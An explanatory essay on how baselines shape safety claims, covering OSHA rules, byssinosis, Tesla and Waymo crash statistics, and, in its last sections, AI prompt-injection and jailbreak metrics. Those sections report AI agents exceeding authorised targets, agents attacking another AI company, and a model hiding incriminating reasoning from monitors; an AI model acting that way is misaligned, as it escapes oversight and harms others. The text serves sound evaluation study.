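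The California study could not measure deterrence, because the threat of an inspection applied to both groups. If that threat had already persuaded every firm to reduce injuries by 20 per cent, the comparison would not have detected the reduction. The 9.4 per cent is therefore the additional effect of receiving an inspection. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, argued in testimony to Congress that employers try to follow the rules even without an inspection. If he is right, the full effect of the rules and their enforcement is larger than 9.4 per cent, but the California data cannot be used to test this.

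Levine also estimated that inspections across the country could save employers $9 billion to $18 billion a year. Like many claims of lives saved, this figure is modelled. He started with average claims of $25,253 a year per firm, reduced them by 26 per cent for five years, and added $2 to $5 of indirect costs for every dollar of claims, based on an insurer's survey of business executives. That gave a saving of $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection. He assumed that almost all of the nearly 97,000 inspections a year worked as well as the random ones in California. Using the 9.4 per cent fall in injuries instead of the 26 per cent fall in costs would reduce the saving per inspection to between $36,000 and $71,000.

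### What OSHA promised from new rules

Before OSHA adopts a rule, it projects how many deaths the rule will prevent. Its projections for rules issued from 1987 onwards total more than 2,600 prevented deaths a year. Seong and Mendeloff (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety Standards*, checked six safety rules from the 1990s against death records. OSHA had projected that each would prevent at least 40 deaths a year.

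| Rule | Deaths a year before the rule, according to OSHA | Deaths a year it would prevent | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical work, 1990 | 235 | 97 | Average fell from 151 in 1985–1988 to 78 in 1997–2000, partly before the rule |
| Dangerous chemicals, 1992 | 330 | 132, rising to 264 | Fire and explosion deaths fell by about half in 1992, then stopped falling |
| Confined spaces, 1993 | 63 | 54 | Most relevant deaths fell from 38 in 1992 to a low of 12 in 1999 |
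| Electric power, 1994 | 85.5 | 61 | Little lasting change until 1997, then a fall from 44 to 29 by 1999 |
| Logging, 1994 | 158 | 111 | No sizeable fall by 1999 |
| Scaffolds, 1996 | 79 | 47 | Four fewer fatal falls in 2000 than in 1996 |

Seong and Mendeloff concluded that OSHA had probably overestimated the number of deaths prevented in all six cases. For the first two rules, its baseline count of deaths was too high. OSHA's analysts counted a death as one the chemicals rule might prevent if a worker had misjudged a hazard or used an unsuitable procedure, even if chemicals and explosions had played no part. They then multiplied the total by 1.54 to allow for unreported deaths. The baseline counts improved once the official count of deaths became available in 1992.

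The share of deaths that each rule would prevent was too high every time. For the electrical rule, OSHA multiplied four percentages together, three of them from a contractor:

0.89 × 0.75 × 0.73 × 0.85 = 0.41

These were the share of electrical injuries that the rule covered, the share related to work practices rather than faulty equipment, the share of exposed workers who would receive training, and the share of injuries not caused by human error. The last makes little sense, because the rule mainly required training, which is supposed to reduce human error. Seong and Mendeloff found that OSHA also tended to assume that training would end all unsafe behaviour. In several cases it defended its estimate for one rule by pointing to similar estimates for others.

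OSHA's staff replied that these figures were not predictions but estimates of what would happen if every employer complied. Seong and Mendeloff accepted part of this defence, since OSHA has to calculate the cost of a rule on the same assumption. However, even when an employer complies fully by training its workers, they may go back to their old habits. The death records don't show whether employers ignored a rule or the rule did not work, although the first problem might call for more inspections and the second for a better rule.

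For three of the rules, some states already had similar requirements, so Seong and Mendeloff could use those states as comparison groups. In the year the confined spaces rule took effect, deaths fell from 31 to 24 in the 44 states where it should have made the most difference, and from 7 to 3 in the other six. A difference-in-differences calculation using the number of deaths suggests that the rule prevented three deaths. Using percentages, it suggests that the rule prevented none, because deaths fell by 23 per cent in the 44 states and by 57 per cent in the six. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were so few deaths. In logging, the death rate also fell more in the states with stricter rules of their own. Growing use of machines for cutting and trimming trees should have made the work safer everywhere, which makes the lack of progress after the logging rule more surprising.

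Seong and Mendeloff left out rules with small projected benefits, which made them less likely to find underestimates, and they made few adjustments for other influences on deaths. They say their results may be enough to rule out a 70 per cent fall in deaths, but not necessarily a fall of 10 or 20 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall could matter, since in logging it would mean about 16 fewer deaths a year, at a projected cost to employers of $12.5 million, or roughly $800,000 per life.

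### The cotton dust rule

Defenders of regulation often cite a rule that seems to have done far better than OSHA promised. Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, which begins with a tight chest and breathlessness on the first day of the working week and can become permanent. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust in textile mills. Feldman attributes the following figures to a Department of Labor report from 1978 and a study from 1983:

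- 51,290 cases before the rule
- 29,245 cases expected under the rule
- 1,710 cases found in 1983

This is a fall of 97 per cent, when the Department of Labor had expected 43 per cent.

The first figure was an estimate. A study for OSHA had found that about 233,000 workers in cotton textile manufacturing may have had significant exposure to dust. The 51,290 cases would be 22 per cent of them, close to the 20 per cent that the CDC, the US public health agency, gives for cotton workers in the early 1970s. The department may therefore have multiplied a rate from a sample of mills by the size of the workforce.

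The industry disputed such estimates at the time. In its brochure *Cotton Dust . . . The Facts* (1980), the American Textile Manufacturers Institute objected that the main study behind an OSHA projection of 84,000 cases had covered only about 1,800 workers at five mills in 1970–71, before many companies had controlled their dust. The institute had submitted medical records of 37,000 employees, less than 1 per cent of whom had both the symptoms and a poor result on a breathing test. A rate of 1 per cent among the 233,000 workers would mean 2,330 cases. If that was the true number before the rule, it fell by only 27 per cent, to 1,710.

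The manufacturers had an interest in a low count, and their definition of byssinosis helped produce one. The research behind OSHA's rule included even the mildest grade of the disease, whereas the industry counted only workers who had both symptoms and a breathing problem that a test could detect. A stricter definition lowers the count even if nobody's lungs are healthier. The figure of 1,710 is also about 0.7 per cent of 233,000, so it may come from company records like those behind the 2,330. In that case, much of the 97 per cent fall could reflect a change in how researchers identified the disease.

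OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985), which revised the rule, cites two newer sets of medical records, covering about 41,000 and 52,000 textile workers, in which the prevalence of byssinosis was below 1 per cent. OSHA took this as proof that its rule had worked, though it acknowledged that neither was a formal epidemiological study or had a control group.

Company records also miss people who have left. James Merchant, a leading researcher on the disease, told OSHA that better dust control was the most important reason for the improvement. But he added that mills now used medical tests to choose new employees, and that older and disabled workers had retired, which left "a highly selected and relatively healthy workforce". A study of long-serving textile workers in South Carolina included retired people and found byssinosis in 18 per cent of them in 1979, compared with 1 per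 cent of people in a Connecticut town. Chronic bronchitis, coughing and wheezing were most common among those who had retired before the study began and least common among those still working, so a survey of current employees can miss many of the sick. The study does not show how the rule affected newer workers, because the people in it had breathed the much dustier air of earlier decades.

Some of the improvement also came before the rule. Burlington Industries, a large textile company, had improved its workers' health in the 1970s with dust control and medical checks. OSHA did not require mills to meet the limits through ventilation and better machinery until March 1984, after the study that found 1,710 cases. Most mills had complied early, according to Merchant, and some may have acted because they expected regulation. But if the baseline is from the early 1970s, the rule gets credit for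 everything mills did after that date, whatever their reasons.

The best evidence for the rule comes from comparisons between workers exposed to different amounts of dust. In yarn manufacturing, Merchant's research found byssinosis in 26 per cent of workers at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre and in 13 per cent at 200, the limit OSHA chose. This suggests that reducing dust from 500 to 200 micrograms would roughly halve the share of workers with the disease. OSHA expected medical checks and transfers to less dusty jobs to reduce it further. A large benefit is therefore plausible, but the 97 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of it.

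### When injuries go unreported

OSHA also heard that some cotton workers refused medical examinations because they feared a transfer to lower-paid work. Anyone who stands to lose by reporting an illness or injury has a reason to hide it, so reported cases can fall without any improvement in safety.

Suppose workers at a factory have 20 injuries in a year and report 18 of them. The managers then offer everyone a bonus for each month without a recorded accident, so a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses everyone that month's bonus. If there are 20 injuries again the next year but workers report only 12, the recorded number falls by a third. The managers could honestly credit their safety scheme with this fall.

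OSHA once gave firms a similar incentive. From 1981 to 1988, inspectors at a site first calculated its injury rate from the firm's own log, and did not inspect further if the rate was below the average for manufacturing. Ruser and Smith (1988) found evidence that this led firms to under-report injuries by 5 to 14 per cent. An error of that size could hide the whole effect of the inspections in California or produce a false effect as large. Counts can also rise when reporting improves. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

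OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program recognises firms with good safety systems and exempts them from routine inspections. Its members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a firm needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Some have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those firms can join. The members' records then appear to show that the programme made them safer. A fair evaluation would follow all 100 firms from when they adopted the methods.

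Insurance claims are a better source of injury data than a firm's log because an inspection doesn't change the incentive to file a claim. But many injured workers never file one, and a scheme that discourages reporting may also discourage claims.

Deaths are much harder to hide. The official count draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, insurance records and other documents, and each case normally needs two independent sources. But deaths are too rare to show how safe a single employer is. At the 2010 rate of 3.6 per 100,000 workers, a firm with 1,000 workers would average one death about every 28 years. It would have a 70 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and an 84 per cent chance if its death rate were half as high.

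Even the 409 inspected firms in California had too few workers for a study of deaths. They employed about 34 people each, or 14,000 in total, so at the national rate they would have had one death every two years. An analyst comparing one year with the next would need about 760 deaths in the first year to distinguish a 10 per cent fall from chance. At the same rate, that would require a workforce of about 21 million.

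## The human driver as a baseline for self-driving cars

A developer that claims its self-driving car is safer than a human driver needs to estimate how often people would have crashed driving the same miles, on the same streets and at the same hours. This counterfactual can't be observed, so analysts usually have to use the crash rate of people who drove elsewhere, often in older cars. To make the comparison fair, they have to match the place, the type of road, the age of the vehicles, the definition of a crash and how crashes are reported.

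A mismatch in any of these can look like a safety gain. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles on slow streets and 4.5 on faster roads, and drive a fifth of their miles on slow streets. Their overall rate is 4. A self-driving car that stays on slow streets and crashes as often as people do there has a rate of 2, so its maker could claim a 50 per cent reduction.

Differences in reporting usually bias the comparison the other way, against self-driving cars. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) summary of its own research, around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. But until 2025, US rules required self-driving car companies to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

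### Autosteer and the missing miles

In January 2017 NHTSA announced that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40 per cent, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, which helps keep a car in its lane. The baseline was the same cars' crash rate before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or the miles driven.

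Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data and obtained them in November 2018. Its 2019 paper, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, gives the totals behind the claim as 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it.

To divide a car's mileage into before and after, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and many of these were missing. The 43,781 cars fell into four main groups:

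- For 5,714 cars the two readings were identical, so the mileage at installation was clear.
- For 8,881 cars the readings differed, and NHTSA ignored the miles in between. These came to about 59 million, or 2.6 times the earlier mileage that it did count for these cars.
- For 14,260 cars only the later reading existed. NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer for this group but no miles.
- For 14,791 cars neither reading existed. NHTSA treated them as sold with Autosteer, although three had crashed before they had it.

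Leaving out miles raises a crash rate. NHTSA left out miles from both periods, but it left out a larger share from the period before Autosteer, so the earlier rate rose more. The table shows the result under different treatments of the missing miles. The two middle rows are rough calculations from Quality Control Systems Corp.'s figures.

| Cars and miles included | Airbag crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
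|---|---|---|---|
| All cars, NHTSA's method | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Only cars with miles counted in both periods | 1.05 | 0.94 | −11% |
| The same cars, with the ignored miles split equally between the periods | 0.72 | 0.75 | +4% |
| Only the 5,714 cars with complete data | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |

The 59 per cent rise does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. It is based on 32 crashes before installation and 64 after, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval from a rise of 4 per cent to one of 143 per cent. The 5,714 cars were also only 13 per cent of the total and were not a random sample.

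Survival also biases the comparison, because a car scrapped after a crash in the earlier period could never receive Autosteer and may be missing from the data, while a car scrapped after installation would still appear. This would make the earlier crash rate too low and the rise too large. In the firm's statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, which may mean that the data also contain errors. The firm suggested that crashed cars may have driven less because they were off the road for repairs, but it would not vouch for the data.

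The comparison is also biased in Autosteer's favour, because Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked those aids too. NHTSA could have addressed this by asking Tesla about cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer. Quality Control Systems calls these cars "a very natural control group". A separate analysis of insurance records linked Autopilot on the Model S with 13 per cent fewer collision claims, but found no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. The evidence is not enough to tell whether Autosteer made these cars safer or more dangerous.

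### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more recent claims are about Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer, brake and change lanes but still requires a driver to supervise it. Company executives have said it is up to ten times safer than a human driver. The main dispute this time is over the human baseline.

In May 2026 Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* examined the company's statistics with the help of 11 traffic safety researchers, ten of whom considered them misleading marketing. The next month Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate, in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026). The critics identified three mismatches:

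- Tesla counted crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. These include many milder crashes. The senators point out that federal data also have a category for airbag crashes.
- Tesla compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and often lack modern safety features.
- Tesla attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

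A hypothetical carmaker's figures show how such choices compound. Its automated cars have 0.5 airbag crashes per million miles, while ordinary cars have 1 airbag crash and 2 tow-away crashes over the same distance. New cars have 30 per cent fewer crashes than the average car. Using a 30-second window raises the automated cars' crash count by 20 per cent.

| Comparison | Automated cars | Baseline | Apparent reduction |
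|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes with tow-away crashes | 0.5 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Airbag crashes with airbag crashes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| The same, with new cars as the baseline | 0.5 | 0.7 | 29% |
| The same, with a 30-second window | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14% |

The longer window is not always fairer. If a driver takes over to avoid a concrete wall and hits it eight seconds later, FSD probably helped cause the crash, but it probably didn't if the driver took over to park and hit a bollard 20 seconds later. Recording why the driver took over would be better, but a fixed window is easier to apply to millions of cars.

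The senators also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company may miss some of the worst ones. Because a person supervises FSD, its crash rate reflects the person and the computer together, and a low rate would not show how safe the car would be without the person.

Tesla says it filtered the data as little as possible and had to make assumptions because its records and the government's differ. It cites NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries are not reported to police. It acknowledges that such limitations could make its US average too high or too low. In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla described the five-second rule as conservative because it counts some crashes that happened after the system was off. It added that its crash alerts covered nearly any collision at about 12 mph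 or more.

Unreported crashes could bias the result in either direction. But comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes favours Tesla, as does comparing new cars with old ones, and the company could have avoided the first mismatch. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineering professor Phil Koopman concluded that nothing useful could be learned from the claims Tesla published in November 2025, which included "7x fewer major collisions".

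In its evidence for Europe, Tesla uses a closer baseline, manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This removes most of the difference in vehicle age. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 99 per cent fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with FSD. However, drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they switch it off in heavy traffic, the manual miles will include more difficult driving.

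The flaws in Tesla's comparison do not show that FSD is worse than a human driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, claims that it is, partly because recent crashes have risen faster than miles driven. But the post also reports that the share of miles driven away from motorways rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. City streets are harder to drive on, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software had not got worse.

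### How the Waymo study matched its crashes

Waymo runs taxis with no driver in the car and publishes their mileage, which makes a better comparison possible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compares these taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06. The effect ratio is 0.32, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent).

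Most of the work was in making the two kinds of crash comparable. The researchers started with every report that self-driving companies had filed with NHTSA and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
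| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The 159 crashes consist of 80 that the researchers considered reportable and 79 that they marked "maybe". An airbag deployment always counted. Damage to an exposed sensor did not count by itself, because an ordinary car has no such sensor. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged that a police report was unlikely.

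These judgements determine the result. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 incidents per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure about gives 0.5, 88 per cent below the human rate. The first comparison is clearly unfair to Waymo, since people rarely call the police about a scuffed bumper, and the second is probably too generous.

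Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16 per cent of the incidents they had rejected, 42 per cent of the maybes and 68 per cent of the rest. They took this as evidence that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But they had rejected 577 incidents, and 16 per cent of those is about 92. Together, the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers kept. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless cars gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of 59 per cent instead of 68. Officers do not file a crash report every time they attend, so 83 may be too many. The main finding still holds, but the estimated reduction of 68 per cent is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only chance variation.

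### Cities, roads and passengers

The counterfactual baseline is about 192 police-reportable crashes, the number human drivers would have had if they had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at the local rate.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Expected crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference | Difference in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 131 | 31 | −76% | −82% |
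| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 38 | 25 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 21 | 6 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 2 | +4% | No Waymo injury crashes |
| All four | 50.0 million | 192 | 64 | −67% | −80% |

The overall reduction here is 67 per cent, instead of 68, because this calculation weights each city by its share of Waymo's driving. The Austin result means little because it is based on only two crashes.

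Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the differences between cities, including the apparent exception of San Francisco, may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. In the San Francisco area, 53 per cent of the human drivers' crashes in police records involved an injury or death, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco therefore seem to record fewer minor crashes, which would make the human baseline there too low. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold than California, $300 of damage instead of $1,000. For injury crashes, where minor damage matters less, Waymo's advantage is similar in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, although this finding is based on only 14 crashes.

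The roads also differ within each city. About 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo mostly drove in the city of San Francisco, while the human baseline covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so the researchers could not correct for this. Injuries should be less serious on slower streets, which favours Waymo. But these streets may have more junctions and parked cars, so the effect on the number of crashes is unclear.

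Waymo's cars also often travel empty. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody inside, so they could only injure people outside that car. An empty car is a benefit if it replaces a trip that would have put a driver at risk, but not if it adds traffic. At these crash rates, robotaxis could drive about three miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of police-reportable crashes rose.

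The study recorded no fatal crashes involving Waymo. At the human rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, about 1.1 would be expected over the same distance, with about a 33 per cent chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence about deaths.

### Waymo's own figures and the types of crash

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's own data covered 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025. Waymo reports 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, compared with 1.98 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 71 per cent. The IIHS figures for Phoenix, which end a year earlier, are 0.25 and 1.36, a reduction of 82 per cent.

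Waymo's baseline is higher because its researchers add an estimate of the crashes people did not report. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, the IIHS rate of 1.36 becomes 2.0, almost the same as Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues instead left the human count unchanged and removed Waymo's minor incidents. Both adjustments are uncertain, so their broadly similar results are reassuring, but both depend on what Waymo reports about its own cars.

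In Phoenix, Waymo also reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.10. Over 68.6 million miles, that is about one crash, compared with about seven expected from human drivers. If seven is right, there is a less than 1 per cent chance of seeing one crash or none by luck alone, so this is much stronger evidence than the absence of deaths in the IIHS study.

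*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies with the mix among human drivers for 2021 to 2024, a method that requires no mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as one struck them, while among human drivers the two were equally common.

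These results can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet's share of single-vehicle crashes would also fall if it had the usual number of them and twice as many of every other type. The results are consistent with the IIHS rates, in which single-vehicle crashes were 85 per cent lower, a larger drop than for crashes overall. But both studies use the same federal reports, so this agreement is only a partial check.

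The paper also identifies some weaknesses in those reports. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159, even though other drivers usually hit the self-driving car. Companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Tow-away crashes are therefore a poor basis for comparing a robotaxi fleet with private cars.

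Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions written by the companies, and its results matched the structured data on crash type only 74 per cent of the time. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The finding on turning crashes is less secure, because the structured data could not be used to confirm how accurately the model had identified them.

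### Which human driver?

Teoh and colleagues used the average driver as their baseline, an average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They distinguish this from "how well a human could drive" and consider both comparisons legitimate. Streetsblog USA considers the average driver far too low a bar. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

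They disagree partly because each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average driver | Would there be fewer crashes if robotaxis took over miles that people drive now? |
| Sober, attentive driver | Does the car drive as well as a careful person could? |
| New car with driver aids | Would robotaxis prevent more crashes than replacing old cars with new ones? |

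The average driver is a sensible baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, though the benefit depends on whose driving they replace. A service that takes people home from bars may replace some very dangerous drivers, while one that mainly replaces professional taxi drivers may offer a smaller benefit.

A baseline of sober, attentive drivers requires more assumptions, because police records do not show how many miles such people drive. Suppose impaired or distracted drivers do 5 per cent of the driving and account for 30 per cent of the human drivers' crash involvements. Everyone else then has 2.99 involvements per million miles (4.06 × 0.70 / 0.95), and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 57 per cent lower. Impaired and distracted drivers would have to account for about 70 per cent of involvements before Waymo's rate was no longer lower. This calculation includes crashes in which a drunk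 driver hits a sober one, since careful driving does not prevent all of those. A careful driver is also a useful standard for judging a particular crash, because the average driver's record does not excuse a robotaxi hitting a child whom an attentive person would have avoided.

Insurance claims allow a direct comparison with new cars. A study published by Waymo, which Jang summarises in the insurance paper, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than the latest cars with driver aids. These percentages are uncertain because Waymo had only nine property claims and two injury claims. Liability claims also leave out many crashes in which someone else was to blame.

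Changing the baseline makes little difference to Waymo's result because its estimated advantage is so large. The same percentages imply that the new cars had about 14 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average vehicle. A car with a driver aid that had 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average vehicle would therefore be no better than an ordinary new car.

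## Choosing the baseline for an AI model's safety gain

An AI developer that reports a safety gain usually has several baselines to choose from. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 prompts that ask for something harmful, such as help with a scam, and it gives harmful replies to 4 per cent of them. With its safeguard, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, switched off, the figure is 20 per cent. The figure for the company's previous model is 8 per cent, and for a rival's model 5 per cent. The trend among models of different abilities predicts 6 per cent for a model this capable.

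| Baseline | Harmful replies | Reported reduction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the safeguard | 20% | 80% | How much does the filter do on this model? |
| Predecessor | 8% | 50% | Will users get fewer harmful replies if they upgrade? |
| Rival | 5% | 20% | Which product is safer to buy? |
| Trend for models of equal ability | 6% | 33% | Is the model safer than its ability would predict? |

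All four percentages are correct, but the 80 per cent doesn't measure progress, because the previous model may have had a filter too. The difference from the rival may also be due to chance. It is 40 harmful replies against 50, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 9.

Testers can measure every baseline in the table except the ability trend, which they have to estimate from other models. Developers publish many comparisons with these baselines in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

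### The same model without its safeguards

AI agents that browse the web are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page the agent reads. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 4.8 model, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, which draws on the model's May 2026 system card. The effect ratio is 0.016, a reduction of 98 per cent.

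This kind of comparison comes closest to isolating what a safeguard does, because the model stays the same. But it measures all the safeguards together. The model without them has also had safety training, so the 98 per cent figure leaves out whatever that training achieved. Like NHTSA's baseline of unbelted car occupants, this one is useful mainly for judging the equipment, since few companies would release the model without safeguards.

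The reduction also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a filter halves the success rate of each attempt, from 10 to 5 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries falls only from 79 to 54 per cent, a reduction of 32 per cent. VentureBeat reports that in a test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, a reduction of 27 per cent.

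### Predecessors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one prompt injection test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a relative reduction of 94 per cent.

OpenAI took its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, and it warns against comparing the new results with scores in earlier cards. This avoids the kind of error people make when they compare new WHO estimates of road deaths with old ones. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard, because OpenAI changed the data, the training and the model's ability at the same time. To measure the effect of one training method, OpenAI would have to retrain Astra without that method.

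The choice of test prompts also favoured the new model. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. For a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it instructed attacker models to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for the earlier models are therefore "expected".

This bias can be large. Suppose two equally safe models each give harmful replies to 500 of 10,000 prompts, and 200 of those prompts are the same for both. If the developer tests both models on only the 500 prompts that the older model failed, the older model fails all 500 and the newer one fails 200. The newer model then appears 60 per cent safer, for the same reason that the number of crashes falls at junctions chosen because they had a bad year.

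Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Including them helps check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models. A separate test was fairer because its attackers could adjust to each model's answers over several turns. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, so its improvement is more likely to be real.

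OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags relied on that reasoning, they could have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect, much as recorded injuries can fall when workers stop reporting them.

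OpenAI reports on its product page that, in another test, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The 48 per cent figure is for Sol without production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if OpenAI tested Astra the same way. OpenAI designed this test in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another AI company, so this test was also based on a known failure of earlier systems.

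### Rivals

The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt injection test on models from several developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5 it was 2.0 per cent, and the size of the improvement depends on the model it is compared with:

| Baseline | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reduction with Opus 5 |
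|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor | 5.5% | 64% |
| Muse Spark, from Meta | 16.5% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 20.0% | 90% |

The last two rows could help a company choosing an agent in July 2026, but they don't show which of Anthropic's methods accounted for the difference. They went out of date six weeks later, when OpenAI released Astra, which it called its most robust model against prompt injection.

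Buyers can't safely make such comparisons themselves by reading two companies' cards side by side. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, while OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without its production safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities.

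Comparisons between models need matching settings, even when the models come from the same company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 31.5 per cent without safeguards, 0.5 per cent with them, and zero with safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off. Opus 5's improvement could therefore be anywhere from 31.5 percentage points to zero, depending on which of these settings is the baseline. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

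### Ability as a baseline

A more capable model may give fewer harmful replies because it understands requests better, even if its developer has done no new safety work. An analyst can allow for this by estimating how the rate of harmful replies changes with general ability. Suppose three earlier models scored 50, 60 and 70 on a test of general ability and gave harmful replies to 12, 10 and 8 per cent of prompts. A straight line through these results predicts 6 per cent for a new model that scores 80. If the new model's rate is 4 per cent, the trend predicts half of its four-point improvement over the previous model.

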